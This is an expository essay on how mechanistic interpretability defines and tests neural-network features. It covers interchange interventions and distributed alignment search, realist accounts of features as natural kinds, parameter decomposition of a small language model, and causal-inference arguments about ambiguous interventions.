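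Raising the first activation's projection from 3 to 9 means adding 6d, which gives (7.8, 5.4). The output is then 1.4 × 7.8 + 0.2 × 5.4 = 12, as the algorithm predicts. Replacing only the first neuron's value gives (10.2, 0.6) and an output of 14.4. The direction therefore passes a test that the neuron fails, and the researcher did not have to decide beforehand which of them counted as a feature.

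### Interchange interventions and their score

The change from 3 to 9 is an interchange intervention. It patches part of the activation from a source input, here (4, 5, 6), into the run on a base input, here (1, 2, 3). The patched activation always comes from a real run, so the researcher can translate it using the algorithm's value of S on the same source input. Here that value is 9, so that part of the source activation counts as S = 9. If two inputs produced the same state in that part but had different values of S, no consistent translation would exist and the alignment would fail.

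A single swap proves little, since the answer 12 does not even show that the network adds a and b first. An algorithm that starts with b + c would take 11 from the source and add the base's a, which also makes 12. One that starts with a + c would take 10 from the source and add the base's b, again making 12. If the source is (4, 5, 10) instead, the algorithm that adds a and b first would still give 12, but the other two would give 16.

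Researchers therefore run many swaps and calculate the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{network}(b;\, S \leftarrow s) = \text{algorithm}(b;\, S \leftarrow s)\,\big]$$

N is the number of pairs, b is the base, s is the source, and S ← s means that S takes its value from the source. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. The table applies this to the two-neuron network, with outputs rounded to whole numbers.

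| Base | Source | Algorithm's prediction | Swap along d | Swap of neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| (2, 2, 1) | (1, 3, 5) | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| (5, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 2) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (3, 4, 1) | (6, 1, 8) | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| **IIA** | | | **100%** | **25%** |

The neuron's one success is luck, since its exact output was 5.48. The pair is also weak evidence because its base and source have the same c, so replacing the entire activation would give 5 too. If every pair were like this, a researcher could not distinguish a representation of S from a representation of the whole sum. Geiger and colleagues point out that if base and source were always identical, IIA would only measure how often the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs. An IIA score therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know which swaps were used to compute it.

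### Distributed alignment search

Researchers can read the right direction from the weights of the two-neuron network, but they have to search for it in a trained network. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by looking for directions for which the swaps give the results expected from the algorithm.

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network and the number of dimensions, k, to search for.
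2. A program starts with k perpendicular directions, each of length one, and writes them as the rows of a matrix R.
3. It runs the network on a base and a source input, which produce the activations h_b and h_s, and swaps the part of the activation that lies along those directions:

$$h' = h_b + R^{\top}\big(R\,h_s - R\,h_b\big)$$

4. It completes the base run from h′ and compares the output with the algorithm's prediction. The penalty (cross-entropy) is larger the less probability the network gives to the predicted answer.
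5. It adjusts R to reduce the penalty and repeats the process with many pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed.

For k = 1, R is a single direction, and the formula is the same calculation that turned (4.2, 0.6) into (7.8, 5.4). A search that began with the first neuron's direction would have to turn it by about 53 degrees to reach d. The line through d is the only single direction in this network that gives the right answer for every pair.

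The researcher then measures IIA, preferably on pairs not used in the search. DAS looks for directions that produce the predicted outputs, so success on its training pairs is weaker evidence than success on new ones.

### Results in trained networks

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a task in which a network is given two pairs of shapes and should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm records whether each pair matches in its own intermediate variable, then checks whether the two variables are equal. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. Geiger and colleagues first set a network's weights by hand so that it followed this algorithm, and confirmed that it passed every swap, including the 531,441 combinations of one base and two sources in which both variables are swapped at once.

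They also trained a network on the same task. Its weights did not indicate whether it used the algorithm, but with DAS they found a rotation of one layer under which the algorithm was an abstraction of the network. Interventionists hope for this kind of result, because nobody had built the two variables into the network or known beforehand where to look for them.

Results for a language model were less clear-cut. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to add three numbers, a, b and c, each between 1 and 10. They used DAS to search each of the model's 12 layers for the separate numbers, the sum of each pair and the total. Up to layer 4, they could find each number separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. Between those layers, the model appeared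 to shift gradually from representing the separate numbers to representing the total, and no partial sum reached full accuracy. The sum a + b did better than b + c or a + c, probably because the model processes the numbers from left to right and has not yet reached c when it processes b.

The total scored perfectly at every layer, including the early ones where the model had not yet added anything. Pîslar and colleagues had allowed DAS to use 256 dimensions, which were enough to carry everything about the source that affected the answer, so swapping them made the model give the source's answer. They call this hypothesis trivial because it is always accurate but explains nothing about the steps in between.

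Lower scores are hard to interpret too. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an algorithm that passes 70 per cent of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. They suggest that a network may use different methods for different inputs, and let different algorithms cover different groups of inputs. They assign any remaining inputs to the trivial hypothesis. They call the share of inputs covered by a non-trivial algorithm the strength of the hypothesis.

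They also tried this on GPT-2 small trained to evaluate short logical expressions. In one comparison, no single algorithm could cover more than half of the 64 possible inputs without a failed swap, but a combination of two covered 75 per cent, and another combination covered 88 per cent. However, the procedure assigned inputs to algorithms according to which swaps had succeeded, so some of the improvement comes from the selection itself. The evidence would be stronger if a rule for sorting the inputs also worked on inputs the procedure had not seen.

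### Features relative to a map and a set of interventions

Geiger and colleagues define features by how a researcher can intervene on them. They call a set of variables modular features if a researcher can reach them through a reversible translation of the network's state and set them independently. Reversibility ensures that the translation loses no information. Independence means that the order in which the researcher sets two different variables does not matter, and that setting the same variable twice has the same result as making only the second change.

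The digits of a number meet both conditions. Changing the tens digit of 347 to 9 and the units digit to 1 gives 391, whichever change is made first. A later change to the tens digit replaces the earlier one. A single stored number can therefore have several features.

In the two-neuron network, the two neurons are one set of features. The researcher gets another set, S and c, by changing to the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Geiger and colleagues would accept both sets, and which one is useful depends on the algorithm. Overlapping directions are more difficult. In the superposition example, two of the four directions have projections onto each other of −1/3. Starting from zero, setting the first projection to 1 and then the second to 1 leaves the first at 5/9. In the opposite order, the second ends up at 5/9, so these two projections are not modular features.

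A sparse autoencoder could still provide the translation if it reconstructed activations perfectly. In practice it never does, so Geiger and colleagues treat its translation as approximate. They also don't assume that features are linear. If the linear representation hypothesis is true, rotations should be enough to find features, but if it is false, some networks will require non-linear translations. They cite Csordás and colleagues (2024), who found in simple recurrent networks "onion" representations that are not linearly accessible.

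Interchange interventions also give a reason to prefer colour and shape in the example of the bleggs and rubes, which steering alone did not. Swapping the colour coordinate between any two objects always produces the activation of one of the four objects, but swapping along the blegg direction may not. If the base is a blegg, (1, 1), and the source is a blube, (1, −1), the swap produces (0, 0), and all four answers tie. An algorithm with a variable for "blegg, rube or neither" would need an extra rule for this case, which no picture produces.

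Steering has a more limited role. Geiger and colleagues point out that it can push a network into states that no input produces, or change a part that has the same value on every input. It may then show how to control the network without showing how the network normally works. Ablation tests whether the network uses a concept, but not how. For the "blissful" vector, an interventionist would want an algorithm in which the model estimates how blissful each activity is, then uses the estimates to choose. They would test it by swapping two activities' projections onto the vector and checking whether the preferences change as the algorithm predicts.

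### What the view claims and what it needs

For an interventionist, saying that a network computes a + b and then adds c means that some part of it responds to interventions as the variable S does in the algorithm. Experiments can show that this claim is wrong. Researchers can apply the same standard to neurons, directions, attention heads and dictionary entries. Geiger and colleagues argue that the standard can be unusually strict for neural networks, because researchers can measure and set every number in them exactly, which nobody can do with brains, economies or the weather.

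The approach could have helped with the modular-addition network, where the MLP, in the first account, multiplied sines and cosines. An interventionist would have asked researchers to predict how swapping each supposed product would change the output, and then to make the swap.

The view depends on several assumptions. Researchers must limit the alignment map, for example to rotations, because there is a proof that the test is uninformative if any map is allowed. The swaps must also meet Woodward's conditions. A swap combines parts of two real activations into one that may never occur naturally, and this could activate pathways that are dormant in ordinary runs.

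Researchers also need a varied set of swaps and a standard for how much failure to tolerate. Geiger and colleagues let the standard depend on the purpose of the study, since a safety check might require perfect agreement on some inputs and less on others. Finally, researchers have to propose the algorithm. Pîslar and colleagues note that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, because one can always add useless steps, and DAS tests only the ones researchers give it.

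## The view that networks have real units waiting to be found

Realists think that a trained network runs one particular algorithm, out of the infinitely many that could solve the same task, and that its units exist whether or not anyone has proposed them. The lack of an agreed definition of "feature" does not trouble them much. A young science often has to work with terms it cannot yet define, and Williams and colleagues note that people often describe mechanistic interpretability as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers have not yet settled on a shared framework.

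People could recognise gold long before they knew that every gold atom has 79 protons. Biologists used the word "gene" for decades before they knew that genes consist of DNA. In both cases the definition came from a later discovery. But "jade" turned out to cover two different minerals, and phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released, turned out not to exist. A realist therefore has to accept that research might show that features are one kind of thing, are several kinds, or don't exist.

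### An explanation already inside the network

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend the hypothesis that neural networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract and understand. They call this the Explanatory View Hypothesis. Their main argument is that a network that generalises to inputs it has never seen must have learned regularities in its training data, and anything regular has a shorter description than a full list of what it does. For example, thousands of measurements of a pendulum's position reduce to one equation and the starting conditions.

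Some proponents of this view say that a network has an "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structure it has learned. Features are the variables in this account. Researchers cannot see them directly and have to posit them, as physicists posited subatomic particles.

If there is an ur-explanation, researchers can be right or wrong about a network's intermediate steps as well as its output. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts match the network's at every layer. For example, an algorithm that adds b and c first always gives the same answer as the two-neuron adder, but it gets the intermediate sum wrong.

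Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that such explanations are within reach by adapting the No Miracles Argument, a standard argument for scientific realism. According to this argument, science's success at predicting new results would be a miracle if its theories were far from true, so the best theories are probably close to the truth and the things they posit are probably real. They apply this first to the network, whose success on new data would be miraculous if its representations corresponded to nothing in the world. They then apply it to the researcher's explanation. It would be a strange coincidence if the explanation predicted the activations at every layer, and the representations it named passed causal tests, but it did not roughly match the ur-explanation.

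The strength of this argument depends on how often wrong explanations pass the same tests. Suppose that 1 in 100 candidate explanations is right, that right ones always pass, and that wrong ones pass 5 per cent of the time. Of 10,000 candidates, 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones would pass, so a candidate that passed would have only a 17 per cent chance of being right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a formal version of the argument that avoids this base-rate error, but no version can show how demanding the tests in interpretability are.

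Their own example of an explanatorily faithful account is the first explanation of the modular-addition network, which fitted the activations well even though researchers later revised its account of the MLP. Several explanations could therefore meet the definition, which is a problem for the further claim that each network has a single ur-explanation.

### Four conditions on a mechanistic explanation

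Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers only the neural network, which in a language model means the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. It leaves out the larger system, which may include a method for choosing among those tokens, a search tool or several models working together. This is a limitation because people mostly interact with systems.

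An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. If someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it, the explanation is causal but not ontic, because there is no aether. Requiring mechanistic explanations to be ontic makes realism part of the field's definition. An interventionist might correctly predict the result of every swap but decline to say whether the algorithm's variables are real. They then couldn't say whether the explanation counts as mechanistic.

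A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. The law "all metals expand when heated" covers a hot metal rod but doesn't describe what happens inside it. The mechanistic explanation is that the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them. Correlations and statements of purpose aren't causal-mechanistic explanations either. Ice cream sales rise on days with shark attacks, but neither causes the other, and saying that the heart exists to pump blood leaves out the valves and muscles.

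An explanation is falsifiable if some possible result would show that it is wrong. The claim about the "blissful" vector is falsifiable because adding the vector could have lowered an activity's score. The claim is also about the model itself. But no one has described the steps between the vector and the choice, so the claim is not yet causal-mechanistic, and the realist and the sceptic disagree about whether it is ontic.

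This view doesn't require a single best way to write an explanation down. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a good explanation depends on what its readers already know and what they want to do with it. A safety guarantee needs a more precise explanation than a rough attempt at steering does. They also point out that the tools have built-in assumptions. Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are linear and that few are active at once.

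### Explanatory Optimism

A network could have real units that nobody can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that matter to a network's computation but that no one can translate into human terms. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that such concepts are not a serious obstacle. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, provided the intelligence belongs to a suitable "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, the same is true of most of the important behaviour.

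The principle requires only that people could learn the network's concepts with enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory, even if the network does not already think in human concepts. The explanation also has to be fairly short. Its length should grow more slowly than the number of weights, and should not grow with the number of inputs. Without this restriction, a complete record of the network's arithmetic, which researchers already have, would count as an explanation.

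Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either form is true, and they leave the definition of an explanatory complexity class to later work. Yet they call the truth of the weak form a "load-bearing question" for the field. If someone refuted it, they say, researchers should consider working on something else. The realist case therefore depends on two claims, that the units are real and that people can grasp them. The first could be true without the second, but it would not be enough for understanding.

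### What would make a feature a natural kind

Realists also need to explain what makes a grouping real. This applies both to the group of all cases in which a network represents French text and to the group of all features, whatever they represent. The first group could be a natural kind even if "feature" covers several kinds, as "jade" covers two minerals.

The traditional account is essentialism, which holds that all members of a kind share a property that explains their other properties. All gold atoms, for example, have 79 protons, which explains how gold behaves in chemical reactions. A French-text feature would need a similar shared property, perhaps one set of weights that the network uses whenever it handles French. Few biological categories meet this standard, since members of a species vary and may have no such property in common.

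The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser account for such cases. On his view, a kind is a homeostatic property cluster, a group of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No single property is necessary. *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (2026) applies this to medicine and argues that a disease's underlying process is a mechanism that makes its symptoms, prognosis and response to treatment occur together. A doctor who recognises some of these can therefore predict the others.

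To qualify under Boyd's account, a French-text feature would need its own cluster of properties. For example, the feature might be active on French novels and French recipes, make the output more French when strengthened, and make the network worse at French when removed. The weights that write and read the direction would have to explain why these properties go together. A random direction has no such cluster. Neither does a dictionary entry that has memorised one picture of a blegg, because it supports no predictions about other pictures. The "blissful" vector is more promising, but the mechanism behind it is unknown. Some philosophers have used the cluster account to argue that human emotions are not a natural kind. If they are right, a real cluster inside Claude might not match any everyday emotion word.

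Craver (2009) argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that Boyd's account cannot avoid relying partly on human convention to decide which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. Researchers may treat the same cases as one kind or as two, depending on which mechanism they consult.

Craver's problem also arises in neural networks, though he was not writing about them. Suppose the same weights detect French in novels and in legal documents, but different weights in each case use the result to choose the next word. A researcher interested in how the network detects French would count one feature, and a researcher interested in how it writes French might count two. Defenders of Boyd reply that a kind can rest on all the mechanisms that sustain its cluster of properties. Researchers then don't have to choose between mechanisms,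 but they still have to decide where each one stops. Craver's point is still compatible with a modest realism, because once researchers have drawn a boundary, whether the properties inside it go together is a fact about the network.

Slater (2015), in *Natural kindness*, drops the requirement of a mechanism and asks only that the cluster be stable and cohesive. A feature could then qualify because its properties stay together across many texts and prompts, even if no one can say why. This is easier to test, but it gives up the explanation that a mechanistic researcher most wants. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) object to Boyd's account because it excludes kinds that successful sciences use and admits kinds that those sciences do not recognise. They want an account that follows scientific practice more closely. For features, that would mean waiting to see which classifications prove successful.

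### Mechanisms before features

Lee Sharkey, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, also holds that networks have real units, but he takes the basic units to be mechanisms rather than features. In the forum post *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, he argues that the field does have a paradigm, largely inherited from computational neuroscience, and that the paradigm's latest version is in crisis. He suggests defining features as properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms, so "French text" is a feature only if some mechanism in the network responds to French text. Under this definition, a feature is something the network represents, not the part of the network that represents it.

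Goodfire's motivation is that knowing a model has a "Paris feature", for example, is less informative than knowing how the model builds that feature from simpler parts and then uses it. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) adds that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are the natural place to look for them.

In a comment on Sharkey's post, Adam Shai replaced "parameter" with "activation" in its key passage and found that the argument read just as well. Researchers who decompose activations could also define features through mechanisms, and mechanisms through circuits. Sharkey replied that he had not called his approach a new paradigm and that it shares most of the older ideas, though he expects it to reduce confusion about terms such as "feature" and "circuit". Shai is right that the new definition achieves little by itself. Its value depends on whether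 weights divide into parts less arbitrarily than activations do.

### Dividing the weights

A sparse autoencoder divides up the activation for one input, while parameter decomposition divides up the weights, which are the same for every input. The two-neuron network that adds a, b and c shows the difference. Its weights form a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each input, and one can write this table as a sum of two simpler ones:

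$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.6&0.8\\0.8&0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\-0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each piece reads one quantity from the input and writes it in one direction. The first reads a + b and writes along (0.6, 0.8), and the second reads c and writes along (0.8, −0.6). On the input (1, 2, 0), the first piece produces the whole activation, (1.8, 2.4), and deleting the second has no effect.

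One could also divide the table by rows, with one piece for each neuron. On (1, 2, 0), this division needs both pieces, while the division into a + b and c needs only one, so a method that minimizes the number of active pieces would select the latter. But if c were never zero, as in the earlier examples, both divisions would always need two pieces and would tie. The units the method finds therefore depend partly on the inputs.

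*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first method of this kind. It looks for components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for each input. It worked only on toy models, because it took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a method that takes less compute, is more robust, and recovers the known mechanisms of toy models more accurately.

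The method reached a complete, though small, language model in 2026. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights and decomposed 24 of its weight matrices into pieces like the two above, which they call subcomponents. A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then test the estimates by replacing each weight matrix with

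$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,U_cV_c^{\top}+m_\Delta\,\Delta,\qquad g_c\le m_c\le 1$$

Here V_c is what subcomponent c reads, U_c is what it writes, and g_c is its estimated importance. m_c is the share of the subcomponent that stays in place. All of it must stay if g_c is 1, but if g_c is 0, any share may stay and the output should not change. Δ is the part of the original matrix that the subcomponents do not capture, and the method always treats it as removable.

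The method tries some combinations of deletions at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible. This is stricter than deleting all the unimportant subcomponents at once. Two subcomponents might cancel each other out, so that deleting both has no effect but deleting only one does. The method would count both as important.

### Results from a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues found that training left 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents in use, and that an average of 205 mattered for any one token. The table shows how well the model predicted text when they kept different parts of it. The last column gives the share of the original training that the original model needed to predict text equally well.

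| Parts kept | Prediction error (cross-entropy) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with random shares of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The small differences in error are more serious than they look, because language models improve slowly late in training. The decomposition also withstood only a mild search for damaging combinations. After 20 steps of the search, the model's output diverged from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure, but after 160 steps it diverged by 25, compared with 67 when all the weight matrices are removed. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness would be desirable, but they have not agreed on how robust a decomposition needs to be.

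The best result for realists is that the number of subcomponents in use barely depended on how many the researchers allowed. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, and each time about 6,500 to 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. In transcoders, dictionary methods that imitate an MLP layer, the number of active entries grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary's size. The stricter deletion test explains the difference. If a subcomponent split into many narrow copies, the test would sometimes switch several on together, and their combined effect would be too large.

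A case study shows that a small circuit can mislead because it can be sufficient for a model's answer without being the whole mechanism. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents are enough to raise this to 0.895, and they suggest a simple explanation in which one path carries the information that "princess" is female and another detects the verb. But when the researchers put back damaging shares of the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit of 150 subcomponents, found with this test in mind, fell only to 0.443. One of the six also seems to be polysemantic, since it is active for female names and in scientific text, so analysing weights instead of activations has not removed that problem.

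Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a subcomponent by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with the "o" of a surprised face. They compared this edit with small weight additions trained to do the same thing. The edit had fewer side effects across the whole dataset than an addition trained on 10 examples, but more in the text around the emoticons. An addition trained on 947 examples did better than the edit on both measures. The researchers say they picked a favourable case, but the edit is evidence of the kind Hacking valued, because it used a subcomponent as a tool with a mostly predictable effect.

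### Does training produce clean units?

Training rewards a network for accurate predictions, not for having parts that people can tell apart. If two functions can share weights without making the network less accurate, nothing in training separates them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer that a network cannot generalise without structure. Networks trained on randomised data can memorise it, but they never learn to generalise. This is a good reply to someone who thinks a trained network is just a mass of numbers, but it does not show that the structure consists of separate units. The equation for a pendulum compresses thousands of measurements without dividing the pendulum into modules. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also grant that a network may rely in places on memorised answers or faulty rules of thumb.

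Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input. Their finding of 205 active subcomponents out of 9,972 fits this assumption, but their method penalises active subcomponents, which partly explains the low number. The accuracy that remains is better evidence, because it shows that a few hundred subcomponents reproduce much of what the model does. However, some of what the model learned later in training is missing and may not divide as cleanly into subcomponents.

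Shared weights could be a more serious problem. Another commenter on Sharkey's post asks what happens if two unrelated mechanisms each need the full value of the same weight. If the weight is 2 and each mechanism has its own component with a value of 2, the components add up to 4, which doesn't match the network. The method would have to put the shared weight into a single component, and if sharing were common enough, the only component left would be the entire network. Sharkey had argued that a decomposition that adds up to the original weights can't leave out any mechanism. That is true, but a decomposition can add up to the original weights and still contain a large component that no one can explain.

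Toy models cannot settle whether larger networks have real units, because researchers already know that the toy models contain separate mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues say that subcomponents that pass all their tests are strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but they add in a footnote that this assumes larger networks have such mechanisms.

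## The view that a causal claim must first state its target

Some researchers in causal inference, the study of how to draw causal conclusions from data, argue that an experiment can't confirm that "raising the French feature makes the output more French" until someone has said exactly what the French feature is. Without a definition, they argue, the claim doesn't specify what raising the feature involves, and different ways of raising it may have different effects.

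### Two ways to change cholesterol

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines (2004) explain the problem with an invented medical example. Researchers conclude from a survey that high total cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets that lower total cholesterol. But total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. A diet can change the total only by changing one or both, and diets differ in how much they change each.

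In the example, HDL and LDL cholesterol are each either low or high, and total cholesterol is medium if exactly one of them is high. Heart disease affects 10 per cent of people when only HDL is high and 80 per cent when only LDL is high. The rate in the whole population works out at 48 per cent, so a treatment that sets total cholesterol to medium could greatly lower or greatly raise the risk. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous, because the total does not determine the HDL and LDL levels that affect the risk.

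Collecting more data on total cholesterol does not help. Among people who happen to have medium total cholesterol, 61 per cent have heart disease, a figure that neither treatment would produce. A randomised trial would measure the effect of only the drug it used, and Spirtes and Scheines point out that it would not reveal that another drug, with the same effect on the total, could have the opposite effect on the heart. Woodward's conditions for a proper intervention do not rule out the problem either, because both drugs could set the total exactly and affect the heart only through cholesterol.

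A variable can be defined well enough for studying one outcome and too loosely for studying another. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol and is 30 per cent when the total is medium, whichever kind is high. But HDL also causes another disease, which affects 90 per cent of people with high HDL and 20 per cent of those with low HDL, so the effect of medium total cholesterol on that disease is still ambiguous.

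### A sum with no single effect

Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, analyse the problem for linear models. Suppose A is the sum of two parts. Each unit of the first part raises the outcome by 2, and each unit of the second lowers it by 1. Anyone who raises A by one unit has to divide that unit between the parts. If the first part gets a share p, the effect on the outcome is

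$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

With p = 0.8 the effect is 1.4, and with p = 0.2 it is −0.4. The share p can also be below 0 or above 1. For example, raising the first part by 3 and lowering the second by 2 (p = 3) adds one unit to the sum, and the effect is 8. Without some restriction on p, "the effect of raising A" could be any number.

Tsao and colleagues conclude that every causal claim about an aggregate presupposes a rule for dividing a change in the aggregate among its parts, though researchers usually leave the rule unstated. One study they cite used restaurant prices to estimate the effect of calories on body mass index. The estimate reflects the particular calories that people cut when restaurants become more expensive. Applying it to a sugar tax, for example, would require assuming that the tax changes each kind of calorie in the same proportions as restaurant prices do, or that all calories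 have the same effect.

### A direction that mixes sentiment and topic

The same thing can happen with a direction in a network. Suppose one number in a layer, s, encodes how positive a text is, and another, t, encodes how much it is about films. Later layers compute a score, 2s − t. A researcher trains a probe on a collection in which the positive texts are mostly film reviews. The probe learns s + t, which the researcher calls "the positive-sentiment feature".

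Several interventions can raise the feature by one unit. Moving the activation along the probe's direction adds 0.5 to both s and t, which raises the score by 0.5. A steering vector built from reviews on many topics might add 0.8 to s and 0.2 to t, which raises the score by 1.4. A vector built from texts that differ mainly in topic might add 0.2 to s and 0.8 to t, which lowers the score by 0.4. Three teams that each used a different one of these interventions would seem to contradict one another about a single feature, even if all their measurements were correct.

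An interventionist can reply that this ambiguity is avoidable. A doctor cannot set LDL and HDL at will, but a researcher can set every number in an activation, and "add 0.8 to s and 0.2 to t" describes exactly one action. The test for causal abstraction also requires a map from changes in the network to changes in the algorithm. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) applies a similar requirement to cholesterol. A modeller who replaces LDL and HDL with their total has to state which diets count as changing the total. The simpler model's error depends on the range of diets the modeller allows.

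The reply works for the experiment itself, but not for a conclusion about "the sentiment feature", which readers may apply to other vectors with the same name.

But banning ambiguous variables would rule out too many causal claims. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues that causal claims in real life often concern coarse variables whose effects depend heavily on how someone changes them. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) treats total cholesterol as too coarse for a causal model, yet accepts that researchers may sometimes prefer coarse variables. It is more sensible to ask researchers to say how they changed the variable.

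### Predictions that cannot fail

A claim with an unstated target can also be impossible to refute. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with a dialogue. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will not affect A. A normally varies, but when Omar does something that sets B to 5, A is always 1. Sofia tells him he must have intervened on A as well, and he tries again until the result matches her prediction.

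Sofia counts an action as setting B only if A behaves as before. Her prediction therefore cannot fail, and it would come true even if B caused A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, by this standard, every causal model that fits the ordinary observations would also pass every experiment. They list four desirable properties of a rule for matching real actions to a model's interventions, and prove that every rule with all four is circular in the same way. Researchers therefore have to give up at least one property and restrict which actions count.

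Interpretability researchers can make Sofia's mistake when steering fails. If a sentiment vector has no effect, they can conclude either that the network does not use its sentiment feature or that the vector was not the sentiment feature. The second conclusion is sometimes right, since a badly estimated vector steers badly. But if they accept a vector as the sentiment feature only when it steers sentiment, no experiment could show that the sentiment feature has no effect. Any definition that requires a feature to affect behaviour, such as the one from Barez and colleagues, carries this risk. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the vector before they steer with it, on other grounds such as how well it predicts the sentiment of new texts.

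### Estimands and Pearl's ladder

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers state three things. The estimand is the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly, such as the average change in how often a model refuses requests after a given change to one layer. The intervention class is the set of changes that the claim covers. The equivalence class is the set of explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart. In these terms, knowing that someone raised the sum A by one unit does not identify the effect until p is also known, because every value of p fits.

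They sort estimands using the three-rung causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is refusal, including how a model responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safeguards.

| Rung | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations in this layer predict refusal? | One can decode refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
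| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, would a different activation have led to refusal? | The change would have led to refusal in that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

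Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Probing gives evidence on the first rung, while ablation, patching and steering give evidence on the second. Joshi and colleagues think the claims researchers most want to make often belong on the third. Pearl computes a counterfactual by inferring the hidden factors behind the observed run, making the change, and recomputing the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching carries out only the second of these steps.

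This may not limit research on neural networks as much as research on people. The prompt, the weights and any random choices fully determine a run, so researchers can keep them the same, change one activation and see what would have happened. Counterfactual claims, the third rung, are harder to establish when they are about a concept. "If the model had represented less hostility" doesn't specify which activations would have been different, so it is ambiguous in the same way as "lower total cholesterol".

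### Why a low loss does not identify concepts

A sparse autoencoder can achieve a low loss and still mix concepts. Suppose a researcher trains one on the layer that encodes sentiment and topic, using only positive film reviews, with the activation (1, 1), and negative political reports, with the activation (−1, −1). A dictionary entry pointing along (1, 1) can reconstruct all the reviews, and an entry pointing the opposite way can reconstruct all the reports. As with the blegg direction, the sparsity penalty is lower for these entries than for separate ones for sentiment and topic, so the dictionary that mixes the concepts has the lowest loss.

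Describing the entries does not solve the problem, because "positive text" and "text about films" predict the first entry's activity equally well on new texts from the same collection. Joshi and colleagues also cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that automatically generated descriptions can score well even for a network with random weights.

The difficulty extends beyond SAEs. If two hidden variables are independent and follow the same bell curve, a plot of one against the other is a round cloud of points. Rotating the axes leaves the cloud unchanged, so no amount of data could show which axes are the original ones. Joshi and colleagues cite more general proofs that, without extra structure, nobody can recover hidden variables from observations alone. Causal representation learning studies which extra information would be enough. It may come from interventions, natural variation between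 settings, or assumptions such as sparsity. Researchers usually aim to recover the variables up to order and scale, which means that a method may list topic and sentiment in either order and measure each in any units, but must not mix them.

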